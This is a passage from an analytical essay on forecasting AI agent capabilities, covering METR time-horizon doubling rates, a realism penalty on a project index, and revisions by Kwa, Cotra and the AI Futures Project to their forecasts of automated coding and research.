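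The assumed length of the projects doesn't affect this growth rate, because it cancels out when one project horizon is divided by another, but it does affect the size of the penalty. If test horizons kept doubling every 3.6 to 4.3 months after April, they reached roughly 50 to 60 hours in November. Dividing that by the project horizon of 17 hours gives a penalty of three to four. If we use the projects' median length of 11.5 hours instead of 25, the penalty is six to eight, down from about 26 for GPT-5 a year earlier.

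The calculation assumes that longer projects are harder. That was not true of the index in July, though the Center for AI Safety says it may change as models improve. If success rates do not fall as projects get longer, a score does not correspond to any particular length of task. The 17 hours is therefore only a way of expressing the score on METR's scale, and does not mean that agents complete more than half of the ten-hour projects and fewer than half of the 30-hour ones.

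The estimated growth rate may also be too high. One reason is that the projects could be more alike in difficulty than METR's tasks. A small improvement would then let agents complete many more of them at once, so the appropriate curve would be steeper. Raising β from 0.86 to 1.1 reduces the 5.6 doublings to 4.3, or one every three months. Another reason is that the first score is imprecise. If the true score were 5 percent, the top of its plausible range, the starting horizon would be 49 minutes and the doubling time three months.

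The last score has a different weakness, which is that it comes from a single model. The second-best score in Anthropic's table, 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, implies a horizon of 5.5 hours and a doubling every 3.3 months. Part of the apparent growth also comes from the organisers giving later agents better working conditions.

These corrections bring the growth rate closer to METR's and make it hard to be confident that the penalty is shrinking, but the result still isn't evidence that the penalty is growing. Fable 5.2's score would have to be about 13 percent for it to have only kept pace with a test horizon that doubled every 4.3 months.

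The same curve also gives a date for when agents would complete 80 percent of the index's projects. An agent that completes 80 percent of 25-hour projects has a 50-percent horizon of about 125 hours, which is 2.9 doublings beyond Fable 5.2. Agents would get there in about September 2027 if the implied horizon doubles every 3.6 months, November 2027 if it doubles every 4.3 months, and July 2028 if it doubles every seven. The last fifth of the projects may take longer than a smooth curve suggests if they need an ability that agents lack entirely, such as playing a fast game to judge it.

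### How forecasts of the horizon have done

In their 2025 forecast, Kwa and colleagues estimated when AI agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because a new employee typically starts to be useful after about that long. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031. The forecast was for a 50% success rate on software tasks like METR's, so it did not include R or M.

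To see how much the date depended on the data, they randomly varied the tasks, models, human times and fitting method 10,000 times for each source of error. The resulting 80 percent interval for the date was about two years wide. They warned that this calculation left out most of their uncertainty, which was about whether the trend would change and whether the tasks represented real work.

The trend did speed up. If horizons had kept doubling every 207 days from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, they would have reached about six hours a year later. METR's estimate for the best model of April 2026 was 16 hours, nearly three times as long. Even if doublings slowed to every seven months again, horizons would reach one month in April 2028, just before METR's range of dates begins. At the faster rates, they would reach one month between April and July 2027.

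Kwa and colleagues wrote that if the growth of 2024 and early 2025 continued, half of the probability would fall in 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in this forecast because it relied on only seven models, but so far it has been more accurate than their main one.

Cotra also had to choose between a long, slow trend and a short, fast one. In January 2026, she forecast a best horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but she went higher in case growth had sped up. By March she expected more than 100 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably, so she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later.

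For her revised figure to be right, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would have to double about every three and a half months until the end of December. Kinniment and colleagues later found almost exactly that pace. If the horizon grows from April's 16 hours at METR's recent rates, it will reach 63 to 82 hours by the end of the year, while Naam's September estimate leads to a little under 60. The January forecast was therefore probably much too low and the March one somewhat too high, though the starting values are imprecise enough that 100 hours is still possible.

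In April 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI still assumed the slower rate, a doubling every six or seven months, and expected agents to handle week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, October 2026) uses a newer extrapolation to estimate when companies might build software with agents instead of buying it. Based on METR's results for models since 2023, it estimates a doubling time of 129 days. It projects a 40-hour horizon around December 2026 and a 167-hour horizon around September 2027, with a range for the second from April 2027 to February 2028. Using the trend since 2019 moves the two projected dates to November 2027 and November 2028.

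Malo and colleagues expect AI agents to complete month-long tasks at an 80 percent success rate between September 2028 and August 2030, depending on which trend continues. With M at 1, the doubling formula gives a date about five months before September 2028. This is because the formula starts from April's strongest model, which was above the line through all the leading models that Malo and colleagues start from. If that model's result was partly luck, the dates in the first table are a few months too early.

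To test how well an older forecast would have worked, they also fitted a line only to models released before late February 2025. It predicted too short a horizon for all eight leading models that followed, and the typical model had 3.6 times the predicted horizon. This is strong evidence that the old trend was too slow for 2025 and early 2026, but the eight results are not independent, since METR measured all the models with much the same tasks.

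At least one forecast was too high. ryan_greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025, but it arrived about six months later, with Opus 4.6. On this record, forecasters have usually erred by trusting older data too much, and they have been off by months rather than decades.

### Forecasts of automated research

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will replace people in AI research, which requires more than a long horizon on test tasks. Its scenario *AI 2027* described full automation of coding, followed by superintelligence, during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and found in February that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They calculated that at that rate the same sequence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. As more data came in,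 they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent.

The group's forecasts had already moved later than the scenario's dates, then began to move earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system good enough that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

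These dates came from a model that depended on METR's horizons, and its creators became dissatisfied with it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would suffice. People also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as developers use more computing power and better algorithms, and the answer greatly changes the date.

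They therefore began to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and the method extrapolates from how long this gain takes to double. The speedup already reflects any difficulties agents have with real work, so the method needs no separate realism penalty. Its weakness is that companies must estimate the speedup, often from what their employees report.

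Three months later, the group shortened its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. A company with this system would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

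Their most important evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which by their calculation implies that AI makes the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. By this measure, events were five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods. Extrapolating AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to study, gave July or September 2027. The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated pointed to late 2027, while employees' reports of how much AI helped them pointed to mid-2028. Among the runs of the team's full model that matched the 1.7-fold effect, the median was February 2027.

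The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of these methods depend on the same uncertain assessment of one company. Bot Mutiny reports a lower METR estimate of the overall speedup, 1.4 instead of two, which would make AI's contribution only about 1.3. The group published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought they were unlikely to change the main conclusions.

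A superhuman researcher would not necessarily be able to animate an advertisement or design a ring. Only the forecast for all white-collar work covers realistic projects, and its date is much earlier than those in the tables above. With a constant penalty of 30 and a doubling every 4.3 months, agents reach 80 percent success on 40-hour projects in May 2029. For AI to do all white-collar work before 2028, the penalty would have to shrink quickly or AI would have to speed up its own development considerably.

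### What could change the pace

The clearest reason to expect a slowdown is that growth in computing power must eventually slow. Developers have used more of it each year, but the cost would become enormous if they kept increasing it at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues expected this to slow the growth of horizons, with better algorithms making up some of the difference. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers.

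Growth in reinforcement learning could reach a limit sooner. While reinforcement learning uses only a small part of a company's computing power, the company can increase that part tenfold without many more chips. Once the part is large, it can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power. If growth in reinforcement learning was the main cause of the recent speedup, task horizons could go back to doubling about every seven months.

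A return to slower growth would delay the dates but wouldn't undo the progress already made. Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months until the end of 2026 and every seven months after that. With a penalty of 4, the 40-hour project becomes feasible in December 2028 instead of December 2027. That is still more than half a year earlier than if horizons had doubled every seven months since April 2026.

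The main reason to expect faster growth is that AI may increasingly do the research that improves it. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, the 40-hour project would become feasible around August 2027 with a penalty of 4 and January 2028 with a penalty of 30. Even a 10 percent reduction is a strong assumption, because it would make the horizon infinite after 36 months. The 3.6 months presumably already reflects some of AI's current contribution, so halving it because METR found progress at Anthropic to be twice as fast would count that contribution twice.

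Growth could also speed up because agents may not need a very long horizon to complete very long tasks. Cotra argues that people can't usefully split an hour of debugging among several workers, but can divide a month-long software project into fairly separate pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a much larger project and divide it among the rest. One of her METR colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, since that better reflects the part of a task that can't be divided.

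If this works, the doubling formula's requirement of 800 or 6,000 hours is too high. Cotra doubts it will work completely. Even well-organised projects benefit when everyone understands the whole, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might take two months.

The Craft suite, an open-source project, is an early indication of what large groups of agents can do. Malo and colleagues report that its developers set out to recreate 12 commercial programs, including Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD. In 12 days of public work, the project grew to 2.6 million lines of code, and at least 61 percent of the changes credited an AI as co-author. Hundreds of outside contributors also proposed changes, so the agents were not working alone. The project's own plans listed nine of the programs as alpha versions and three as earlier still, and put the typical program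 at 50 percent ready for real work.
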